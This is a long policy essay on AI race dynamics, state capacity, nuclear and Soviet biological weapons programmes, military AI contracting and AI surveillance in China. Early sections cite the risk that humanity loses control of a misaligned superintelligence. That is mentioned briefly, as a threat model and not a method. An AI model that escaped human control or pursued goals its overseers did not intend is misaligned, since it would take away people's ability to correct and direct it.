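In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond to Aschenbrenner. They warn that the United States might lose the race, that the race might start a war, and that humanity might lose control of AI. They doubt that China would let the United States approach a monopoly without attacking, or that the United States could then impose its terms without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. In their judgement, the Trump administration has sought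 dominance and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that its goals would match what people intend. If they are right, the lead would not improve safety, and the main benefit in Armstrong and colleagues' model would disappear.

They are less sure about war than Katzke and Futerman are. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is very close, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over something that looks harmless. But governments have risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which the two powers already dispute, because a large share of the most advanced chips comes from there.

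Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should share what it learns about making AI safe, even without an agreement. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This shows that a very capable state can help its worst enemy with safety while still competing with it. But if Stafford and colleagues are right, sharing safety knowledge might encourage a cautious rival to deploy an AI system it would otherwise have held back.

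Trying to widen a lead can also make a rival more hostile. Suppose a leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of disaster in the first model is 60%. The leader launches a crash programme that raises its lead to 0.3, but the announcement frightens its rival and raises enmity to 1. The chance of disaster rises to 70% despite the larger lead. An open bid for dominance must therefore widen the lead a great deal to offset the enmity it creates. Quietly improving universities or the power grid might widen the lead without causing the same alarm.

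### What the United States and China have done

American officials have talked about a race for some time. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. That December, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most people in US politics wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

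President Donald Trump has since adopted the language. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. The government's actions fit the slogan less well. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, which a government determined to beat China would presumably have tightened. In early 2025, according to Rendall and colleagues, the administration's cost-cutting office targeted every probationary federal employee for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff.

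The staff cuts fit poorly with Wang's finding that leaders who perceive a contest over AI invest more in the state's abilities. The American government declared a race but got rid of many of the experts who might have helped it compete or supervise the companies. Even a state as rich as the United States can declare a race without deciding to build the capacity to compete in it.

Belief in a race has had a clearer effect on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped US states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. At a summit in Paris earlier that year, Vice President Vance warned that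 too much regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI and Google told the government that they were in a global contest. Companies have an interest in making this argument, since it frees them from rules they might dislike anyway.

Abiri argues that deregulation would not make a country safer even if the race were real. Software spreads quickly, and by one measure the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A lead that disappears so fast is a poor reason to give up safety rules permanently. But the narrow gap is also worrying, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes the most risk when its lead is small. And if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months might matter more than it has so far, as those who favour racing argue, and we can't tell from past figures whether it would.

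China's conduct is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, some because they believe it and others perhaps because it is useful to them.

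There is some evidence that China is racing. In September 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large company is racing, but not that the Chinese state is. The lack of public evidence of a state project also proves little, because the government can keep secrets, although Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody could hide a project of the necessary size for long. On current evidence, China looks more like a country that wants to be strong in AI generally than one racing all-out to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could change if Chinese leaders come to believe that the Americans are racing to build it.

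Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about beliefs, because they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite public warnings by leading researchers and company heads, and polls in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In their model, enough of this fear would make a pause serve each state's own interest. But the people who decide would have to share this fear, and most of the evidence concerns scientists and American voters. A Chinese leader may see American polls as a reason to expect either restraint or an opportunity.

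### Belief and competence as causes

American and Soviet history is a better test of what starts a race, because the archives now show what each side knew. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. He then raised its priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The country had hardly become more capable in the meantime, but its government had learned how close the race was. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how public information can lead closely matched rivals to race faster.

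The race for long-range missiles started from a false belief. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the United States might not have raced if it had known the truth earlier.

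But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. The Manhattan Project likewise continued to run unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat had become obvious, according to the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

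In these cases a belief about a rival started the race, and a capable state then had the money, factories and organisation to continue after the belief proved false. A weaker state with the same belief would have built less before it found out. Russia is an example from AI. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but the United States and China are at the forefront today. Capacity alone doesn't lead to a race either, since Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons and chose not to.

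This supports the dual-use objection in a limited form. Greater general competence probably won't make a relaxed government start racing, but it will make a frightened one race faster and for longer. A funder would do more to prevent a race by helping governments understand each other's intentions and verify promises to hold back than by making them better at carrying out large projects. Helping them learn about a rival's capabilities is less clearly useful, because a government can respond by racing harder when it learns that its rival is level or slightly ahead, as the reaction to Sputnik shows.

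## Whether state capacity drives or contains dangerous weapons

Fear of a rival can lead a state to start a weapons programme, but the state must also be able to finish it. Governments of very different quality have tried to build nuclear and biological weapons, and those that succeeded then had to guard them. This history is the nearest thing to a test of how state capacity affects the development and control of a dangerous technology.

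### Why some states finished the bomb

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans asked why some nuclear weapons projects succeed and others fail. He corrected a few entries in a standard list of states that had made a dedicated effort to get the bomb, then measured how long each project ran, from the decision to build a weapon until the first successful test or the government gave up.

| Projects begun | Number | Successes | Average time to success |
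|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970–2001 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The later projects were slower, even though the science was decades old by then and most of these states had run a research reactor before they started. The United States needed three years in the 1940s, while North Korea, which started in 1980, needed 29.

Hymans attributes much of the slowdown to bad management. Nuclear scientists work well if they have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the project, usually out of national pride. Strong, rule-bound institutions make it hard for leaders to interfere with these conditions, but leaders whose power is personal can meddle freely and so unintentionally wreck their own projects. Most of the states that began nuclear weapons projects after 1970 were developing countries with weaker institutions.

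Hymans's main case studies are Iraq and China. China looks like an exception, since Mao ruled in a very personal way and still got a bomb in nine years. But Hymans found that a skilled manager, General Nie Rongzhen, had shielded the scientists from political interference, and that the project did best when officials who favoured orderly administration had more power than Mao's faction. In Yugoslavia, many scientists had moved to the West through programmes for sharing civilian nuclear technology, so when President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few were left to build it.

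Critics found other exceptions. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a published exchange about the book, Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest nuclear project in history although power there was highly personal. The United States, which ran the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Gaurav Kampani asked why Iraq's institutions had ruined its nuclear project but not its missiles or its chemical and biological weapons. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome, and that he put little weight on the index because it was crude.

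His reply is reasonable, but it also means that a badly run state can still run one project well. Other things had also changed by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force, and rivals sometimes attacked, as Israel did when it bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Hymans considered the treaty, alliances, military threats and money, and thought none of them was an adequate explanation. But 17 projects are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

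The data also leave out the states that never tried. A state's chance of getting a bomb is

$$P(\text{bomb}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds if it tries})$$

and Hymans studied only the second factor. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of trying, and better institutions raise its chance of success from 30% to 100%. Its chance of getting a bomb rises from 1.5% to 5%. To cancel this out, the same institutions would have to cut its chance of trying to 1.5%.

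Some capable states don't try to build nuclear weapons. Hymans concluded that Argentina never had a weapons project, although other researchers had listed one. He does list Brazil as having begun one in 1978. Michael Chase, another contributor to the exchange, thought that Japan and South Korea could probably build a bomb quickly, and that American promises to defend them help keep them from doing so. If he is right, their alliances with the United States restrain them, and good administration at home would help them build a bomb faster if those alliances failed. Hymans agreed with Chase. He also argued that advanced countries, including the United States, have always had the greatest capacity to cause havoc, and that scholars worry too much about developing countries.

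### Two dictators who weakened their own states

Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both spent decades and a great deal of money trying to get nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer spent a decade researching the two programmes in archives and through fieldwork, and reconstructed what the leaders, managers and scientists each knew at the time. She summarised this history in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016).

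She argues that dictators of this kind weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands. This helps them survive but leaves the state unable to plan, carry out and review a complicated project. The leader can't tell whether the scientists are making progress, and the scientists don't always know what he wants.

Saddam created a bloated state full of competing agencies. In 1985 his leading nuclear scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody dared to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency. That was a mistake, because Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran that agency, and Saddam put him in charge of the whole nuclear programme.

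Gaddafi did more damage to the nuclear programme by dismantling most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, throughout the 1980s and produced nothing. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Many employees did not turn up for work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had so few scientists.

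Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions slowed Iraq's programme, but they disagree about the effect of Kamil's takeover. Hymans thinks it made political control suffocating. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was starting to progress under him, and that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. On her account, weak institutions delayed an Iraqi bomb by perhaps a decade, and the war over Kuwait then stopped the programme. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she has also offered a rival explanation, that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority.

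These cases are good evidence for the dual-use objection. A programme that made the Iraqi or Libyan government 10% better at carrying out its plans in 1985 would have brought a dictator closer to the bomb. But incompetence creates a risk too, because outsiders struggle to judge what a chaotic state can do. Hymans blames the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly on exaggerated estimates of Iraqi capacity.

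### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a convention that banned them. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg (2014) told a US congressional committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the programme violated the convention from the day it took effect in 1975. His account draws on a history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, based largely on interviews with former participants and documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee.

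The programme had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. At least seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. *Biological Weapons*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak workforce at between 25,000 and 32,000.

Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian business. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that this cover worked well because the Soviet Union already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements from microbes, and a few more institutes did not look strange. Soviet officials classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons, because it was illegal. Western governments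 did not learn its full extent until senior scientists began to defect in 1989.

Zilinskas also describes why the Soviet state built the programme. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading biologists thought they could get money to catch up in genetic engineering by promising the armed forces new weapons. The generals tended to want whatever technology the Americans had, and many believed, or claimed to believe, that the United States had secretly kept its own programme. The Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, left military matters to the defence ministry, which it hardly supervised.

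American intelligence had for a while used a double agent to encourage the false belief that the US programme continued. Leitenberg thinks this did not affect the Soviet decision. Either way, the Soviet state had the scientists, factories and secrecy to act on its suspicion for two decades.

None of this required an especially efficient state. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy hampered Soviet scientists so much that some faked results. They still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. A state that can command enough people and money can evidently make up for a lot of bad administration. A capable state may also give a weapon low priority. The American programme, in a richer and mostly better-run country, stayed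 weak for that reason and because it had no unified management.

The programme was also hard to stop. Military officials regularly lied about it to President Gorbachev and the Politburo, although Gorbachev knew it existed and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it existed and promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their jobs. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin expected a decree to be enough and then lost interest. More control over the armed forces would have helped only if Yeltsin had been willing to use it.

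### Guarding and checking weapons

A state that has built dangerous weapons needs to know how many it has, where they are and who can reach them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons spread over what became 15 countries. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with some of the largest nuclear arsenals in the world. Thousands of weapons scientists had skills that another government might want to buy.

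Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, wrote the law that set up a rescue programme. The United States would pay former Soviet states to gather their weapons in fewer places, guard them, count them and destroy many of them. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, or DTRA, lists these results after more than 25 years:

- It destroyed 2,531 missiles, which put up to 7,616 warheads out of use. These included every missile and warhead in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.
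- It improved security at 24 nuclear storage sites and helped to make more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or destruction.
- It replaced paper records of nuclear weapons with an electronic inventory that staff could update in real time.
- It provided civilian jobs for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

According to a 2013 scorecard from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the programme had deactivated 82% of the 9,265 warheads it aimed to deactivate by 2018, or 57% of the initial total of about 13,300.

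These are the agency's own counts of its work, and they don't measure how many warheads thieves would otherwise have stolen. The programme also needed the consent of the governments that owned the weapons. But the outcome was far better than many people might have expected when a state with that many weapons collapsed. Leitenberg adds that almost none of the Soviet biological programme seems to have spread to other countries.

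Treaties depend on a different ability, that of checking what the other side is doing. Britain's first draft of the biological weapons convention included on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed them, along with a ban on research, and the Soviet Union then cheated for years without anyone proving it. Yet in 1987, while his government was still hiding its biological weapons, Gorbachev signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that let American inspectors into Soviet bases.

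Checks on the biological sites came later and were only partial. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories remained closed. Biopreparat's institutes did let inspectors in, because they had something to gain. American and European money helped convert them to civilian work, and the visits that came with it gave foreign governments some assurance about what the institutes were doing.

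### Whether the same abilities did both jobs

To a large extent, the abilities that built these weapons also kept them under control:

| Ability | Use in building weapons | Use in containing them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific expertise | Designing warheads and more dangerous microbes | Understanding what an inspector sees and converting laboratories |
| Records | Planning production | Noticing that a warhead is missing |
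| Guards and secrecy | Hiding a treaty violation | Keeping thieves away from weapons and designs |
| Civilian industry | Providing cover for Biopreparat | Giving weapons scientists other work |

Outside inspection and independent oversight are the main exceptions, because neither does much to help a government build a weapon. The Soviet biological programme had neither. More of the kinds of capacity in the table would not have provided them, and better secrecy would have made both harder.

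It also matters whether a state is strong before or after it acquires dangerous weapons. Libya never became capable enough to build a nuclear bomb, so it had none to lose. The Soviet Union built an enormous arsenal and then collapsed, so the main danger was no longer its government but anyone who could bribe a guard to get a weapon. Weakening a state that already has such weapons is reckless, even if its aims are bad. The United States evidently agreed, since it paid to help secure its former enemy's warheads. The argument for strengthening every state is much weaker when the weapons don't yet exist.

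After a political collapse, a government with frontier AI might similarly still have the model but no reliable people to guard it.

### How armed forces use AI now

In 2026 the US armed forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in the fighting with Iran. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions both cases briefly but doesn't describe what the model did. The public doesn't know how much it was used to analyse intercepted messages or to select buildings to bomb, which are very different tasks.

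The US government depends on private companies for this technology. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that this puts any government in a bind. Companies innovate best when officials leave them alone, but then they may refuse to build what the armed forces want, or sell it to a rival. Tighter control makes them less inventive. A government can respond in four ways:

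| | By building its own abilities | By setting rules |
|---|---|---|
| **With companies' cooperation** | Joint development | Voluntary guidelines |
| **By command** | Development inside the state | Binding rules with penalties |

Johansen and Kruck expect fast technical change to push governments towards voluntary guidelines, and strong rivalry between states to push them towards doing the work themselves. When both pressures are strong, they expect governments to choose binding rules and penalties. They traced American policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. They found that the United States moved from joint development to guidelines, then to development inside the state, and finally to binding rules, and that no arrangement satisfied officials for long.

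The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in early 2026 fits this account. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. As Winter and Bullock saw it, the company was trying to restrain the state, and the state punished it using legal powers over business that are an ordinary part of state capacity.

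Contract terms are a weak safeguard even when the government agrees to them. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the company from keeping any data, so the company can't see how officials use its model. Companies can also change their minds, and a department that one company refuses can go to another.

The public rules are also limited. In the United States, a defence department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. No specific rules cover general-purpose models in the armed forces, although such models might eventually command whole battalions. Forethought wants Congress to legislate limits, partly because a government could use these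 systems against its own people.

FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 participants, recommends stricter approval for riskier military uses, independent reviews, logs that auditors can check, and tests of how well people work with the systems. Like Vaintrob, it calls for a government with enough expertise to judge companies' claims itself. But the same expertise, along with access to models, can also help a state compete with its rivals. A recent executive order, for example, gives some US agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Testers could use that time to look for dangers, but an intelligence service could also use it to get ahead of its rivals.

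In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was a sensible place to start, because neither government had much reason to want the opposite. The agreement did not cover conventional weapons and included no means of checking compliance. Checking would be difficult in any case, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a target for ten minutes or approved the machine's suggestion in two seconds.

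### Where the nuclear analogy fails

American officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison useful in one respect, because both technologies place enormous responsibility on single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But AI models, unlike nuclear weapons, are released for the public to use and improve, and the harm from a release comes later, from what users do with the model.

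Private development also weakens the lesson of Iraq and Libya. Those governments had to organise the science themselves and were too dysfunctional to do it. A dictator today could rent a capable model, or download one that its developers have released, without managing any AI researchers. He would still need staff who could connect it to his weapons and police files, and Libya, which left crates of equipment unopened, shows that buying equipment isn't the same as using it. But his staff could increasingly get help with installation from the model itself, which they couldn't get from a laboratory instrument. General incompetence may therefore protect the world less from AI than it did from nuclear weapons.

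Trained AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, but copying a model takes only storage and a connection. Running the copy at scale still takes many chips. A programme like Nunn and Lugar's can shrink an arsenal by destroying missiles, but it could not clean up after the theft of a model, because deleting one copy achieves little if someone else has another.

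Training frontier systems leaves physical traces. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model national AI power in terms of data centres, chips, electricity and cooling water, which outsiders can estimate and attack. They mention that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones. Inspectors could count data centres much as they counted missile silos, but they could not tell from outside whether the chips were being used to screen X-rays or plan an attack, and the same chips could be used for both on the same day.

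AI looks more like biology than like nuclear weapons in that military work can pass as civilian. The laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, had plausible civilian uses, and foreign governments learned the truth mainly from defectors. The programme needed dozens of sites and tens of thousands of people, yet the Soviet Union kept its full scale hidden for well over a decade. A government that wanted to hide a military use of AI might need only a few trusted engineers and part of an ordinary data centre.

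## Whether capable states use AI to watch and repress

Governments hide most of what they do with military AI, but Chinese police forces buy surveillance systems through public contracts. Economists have used those contracts to measure what happens after police buy the systems.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition helps an autocratic government stay in control, and whether buying it for that purpose helps the companies that make it. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial recognition firms. About 28,000 of the contracts came from police and other security agencies. One, signed in Heilongjiang Province in 2018, was for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. For each quarter and each prefecture (an administrative area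 between a province and a county), they compared the purchases with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

Security agencies bought more after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter (one standard deviation), its purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly just before unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to events.

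Something else might still cause both the unrest and the purchases, as when a booming city has more protests and more money for police equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials don't control. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a city's weather affects whether its residents join in. An algorithm picked the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which left the researchers little room to choose convenient ones. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, with a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather could in principle affect police budgets in other ways, but weather on its own did not predict purchases, and adjusting for local income and tax revenue made little difference.

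It is harder to test whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest leads to less of it in places where the police already own more of the technology. Leaving out the control variables, their main estimate is

$$U = 0.92\,W - 0.01\,A - 0.23\,WA$$

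where $U$ is unrest, $W$ is how much the weather favours it, and $A$ is the amount of AI the local security agencies had already bought, all in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, one extra unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. Where the police have one standard deviation more AI, it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Buying cameras along with the AI cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did nothing detectable. The figure of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

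The evidence suggests that police use of AI, rather than a government's general ability to adopt new technology, suppressed protest. If the explanation were that well-run local governments both buy AI and keep people content, AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should also go with less unrest, but it had no clear effect. Past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result either.

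The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of a first security contract in a restive prefecture, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of them were for commercial customers. Firms that won their first contract from a hospital or school in an equally restive place gained less, so political connections alone don't explain the difference. Police contracts give a firm money and access to huge amounts of data, and the firm can reuse what it learns. Firms without contracts were no worse off.

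Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, but Beraja and colleagues don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Most of the new products were small improvements. The cycle may also slow itself, since police buy AI in response to unrest and the AI then reduces unrest. The data end in 2020, before language models could read and summarise a suspect's messages.

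### More prisoners and less welfare

A government that can identify its opponents may also spend less on everyone else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) starts from the problem that dictators can't tell the few people who would organise a revolt from the many who are merely dissatisfied, because people hide their real opinions from a government that might punish them. Dictators therefore spend money on welfare and public services to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than buying off everybody.

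Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China built in stages. The first stage, completed in 2005, linked population databases to terminals in hotels, internet cafés, railway stations and airports. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. A later stage added street cameras. Some places got each stage before others, so Xu could compare how the earlier and later places changed over time.

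Counties where the first stage was complete increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12% more than other counties, depending on the method. Their welfare spending still rose, but it ended up about 31 million yuan lower than if it had kept pace with the other counties. A tight budget doesn't fully explain the slower growth, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and farming was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security.

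Counties that got the cameras early detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than others, a large increase given an average of 0.13. The result held when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest. But it rests on only about 4,500 usable cases that human rights groups recorded over twelve years, and they must have missed many. By 2017 the gap between these counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

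The places that finished the first stage early may also have been better run already, since the ministry gave about 40 prefectures awards for their work on it. Xu's comparisons control for fixed differences between counties, and one version matches counties with similar earlier trends. But they can't rule out that the most efficient police forces were about to become more repressive anyway. If so, the results would more closely fit the dual-use objection, which is about capacity in general.

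### Exports, and surveillance in democracies

Governments can buy this technology from abroad. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by the Chinese firms they studied. Among firms whose first contract was in a restive area, those hired by the police were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than those hired by another public body. That made them roughly three times as likely to export, though very few firms exported at all. An older list of international AI surveillance sales, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers 75 countries.

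Dictatorships and democracies both take part in the surveillance trade. Huawei sold a "safe city" system to Laos, the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Macao and mainland China, and an Israeli firm sold the Brazilian federal police tools that helped them seize drug smugglers' assets. Russia, which has its own leading facial recognition companies, has used the technology on protesters in Moscow.

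These deals show that surveillance technology spreads, but not how it affects the countries that import it. Beraja and colleagues call the evidence of Chinese exports to other autocracies anecdotal, and nobody has repeated their test of the technology's effect on unrest in importing countries. *How authoritarianism transforms*, a review of research on digital dictatorship, also calls for more comparisons between countries. Governments can punish opponents with even crude tools. In 2004 the Venezuelan government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez, and gave officials a simple program for looking them up. Xu cites a study which found that people on the list went on to earn 5% less and were less likely to have a job.

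Democracies also watch their citizens, but opponents of surveillance have more ways to fight it there. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance. Two years later Congress restricted the agency's collection of telephone data. Xu points out that dictatorships were expanding their surveillance in the same period. But the American restrictions depended on a leak, because the public couldn't object to a programme it didn't know about.

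Private companies can also limit what a democratic government does. Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI companies can strengthen a state by supplying surveillance systems or weaken it by refusing to share data. Anthropic's dispute with the US government was partly about whether a supplier could forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not want a supplier to have that power, though this doesn't prove that the government was planning such surveillance.

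### Why stronger states often abuse people less

The strongest states don't have the worst human rights records, so capacity does not make repression worse everywhere. *State Capacity, State Failure and Human Rights* (Englehart 2009) compared countries over time and found that those with lower tax revenue, more corruption and less law and order abused people's personal security more. Personal security here means freedom from political imprisonment and from violence such as killing and torture.

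Englehart's explanation is that weak states can't control their own employees or protect people from one another. A policeman who earns almost nothing may beat people for bribes, whatever the president wants. A local commander may kill a rival, knowing that no court will try him. In a later book with case studies of Afghanistan, Burma and the Indian state of Bihar, Englehart adds that even strong authoritarian states tend to have better human rights records than weak ones.

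*Managing to mitigate abuse*, a study of 134 countries from 1984 to 2010, also found that people were safer from physical abuse where state bureaucracies were stronger, whether or not the country was democratic. Young (2009), in *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights*, suggests another reason, that leaders of strong states feel more secure and so have less cause to repress people. If that is right, adding capacity might make an insecure dictator less repressive.

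This is the best evidence against the dual-use objection in domestic politics. Someone who refuses to strengthen a police force because it might become oppressive should also consider the people its unpaid, unsupervised officers already abuse.

But Chae (2021), in *Are stronger states more humane?*, found that greater state capacity reliably improved human rights only in democracies. Using data on 142 countries from 1981 to 2002, Chae separated abuses that a government orders from those that its agents commit for their own ends. Better control over officials reduces the second kind everywhere, but it doesn't reduce abuses that the government wants, and dictatorships want more of them.

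Suppose a dictatorship's police commit 80 abuses a year on their own initiative and 20 on orders. The state then becomes more capable, which halves the abuses police commit on their own and doubles those they commit on orders. The total falls from 100 to 80, so the country's record improves even though political repression has doubled.

Englehart's own results fit this account. Killings outside the law depended heavily on state capacity, whereas political imprisonment depended more on democracy. Political imprisonment is usually a government decision, and it increased in the Chinese counties Xu studied.

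### Armies, bureaucracies and databases

One way to try to settle the disagreement is to separate the capacity to use force from the capacity to administer. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, looked only at force. Chae examined when 60 governments that fought 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011 killed civilians, and measured military capacity by the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier.

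Two wars show why more capable states could be either more or less repressive. In 2008 Somalia's government, which spent about $2,000 per soldier, was losing its capital, and its troops shelled homes and murdered civilians. In 2009 Sri Lanka spent about $151,000 per soldier. According to the US State Department, its forces shelled an area near a zone where the government had allegedly told civilians to gather, killing or wounding 430 members of the Tamil minority.

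Across all governments, military capacity had no clear relationship with killing civilians. Once Chae took the type of regime into account, a pattern appeared:

| Type of regime | Change in the chance of killing civilians when military capacity is one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | 28 percentage points higher |
| Halfway between | 10 points higher |
| Full democracy | 9 points lower |

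Chae's coefficients imply that the effect changes direction at about 0.74 on a scale from 0 (full dictatorship) to 1 (full democracy). The average government in the data scored 0.59, so a typical government at war was in the range where a stronger army went with more killing. For ethnic groups without political power, a stronger army went with more killing in democracies and dictatorships alike, as Mann's warning about marginal groups would suggest.

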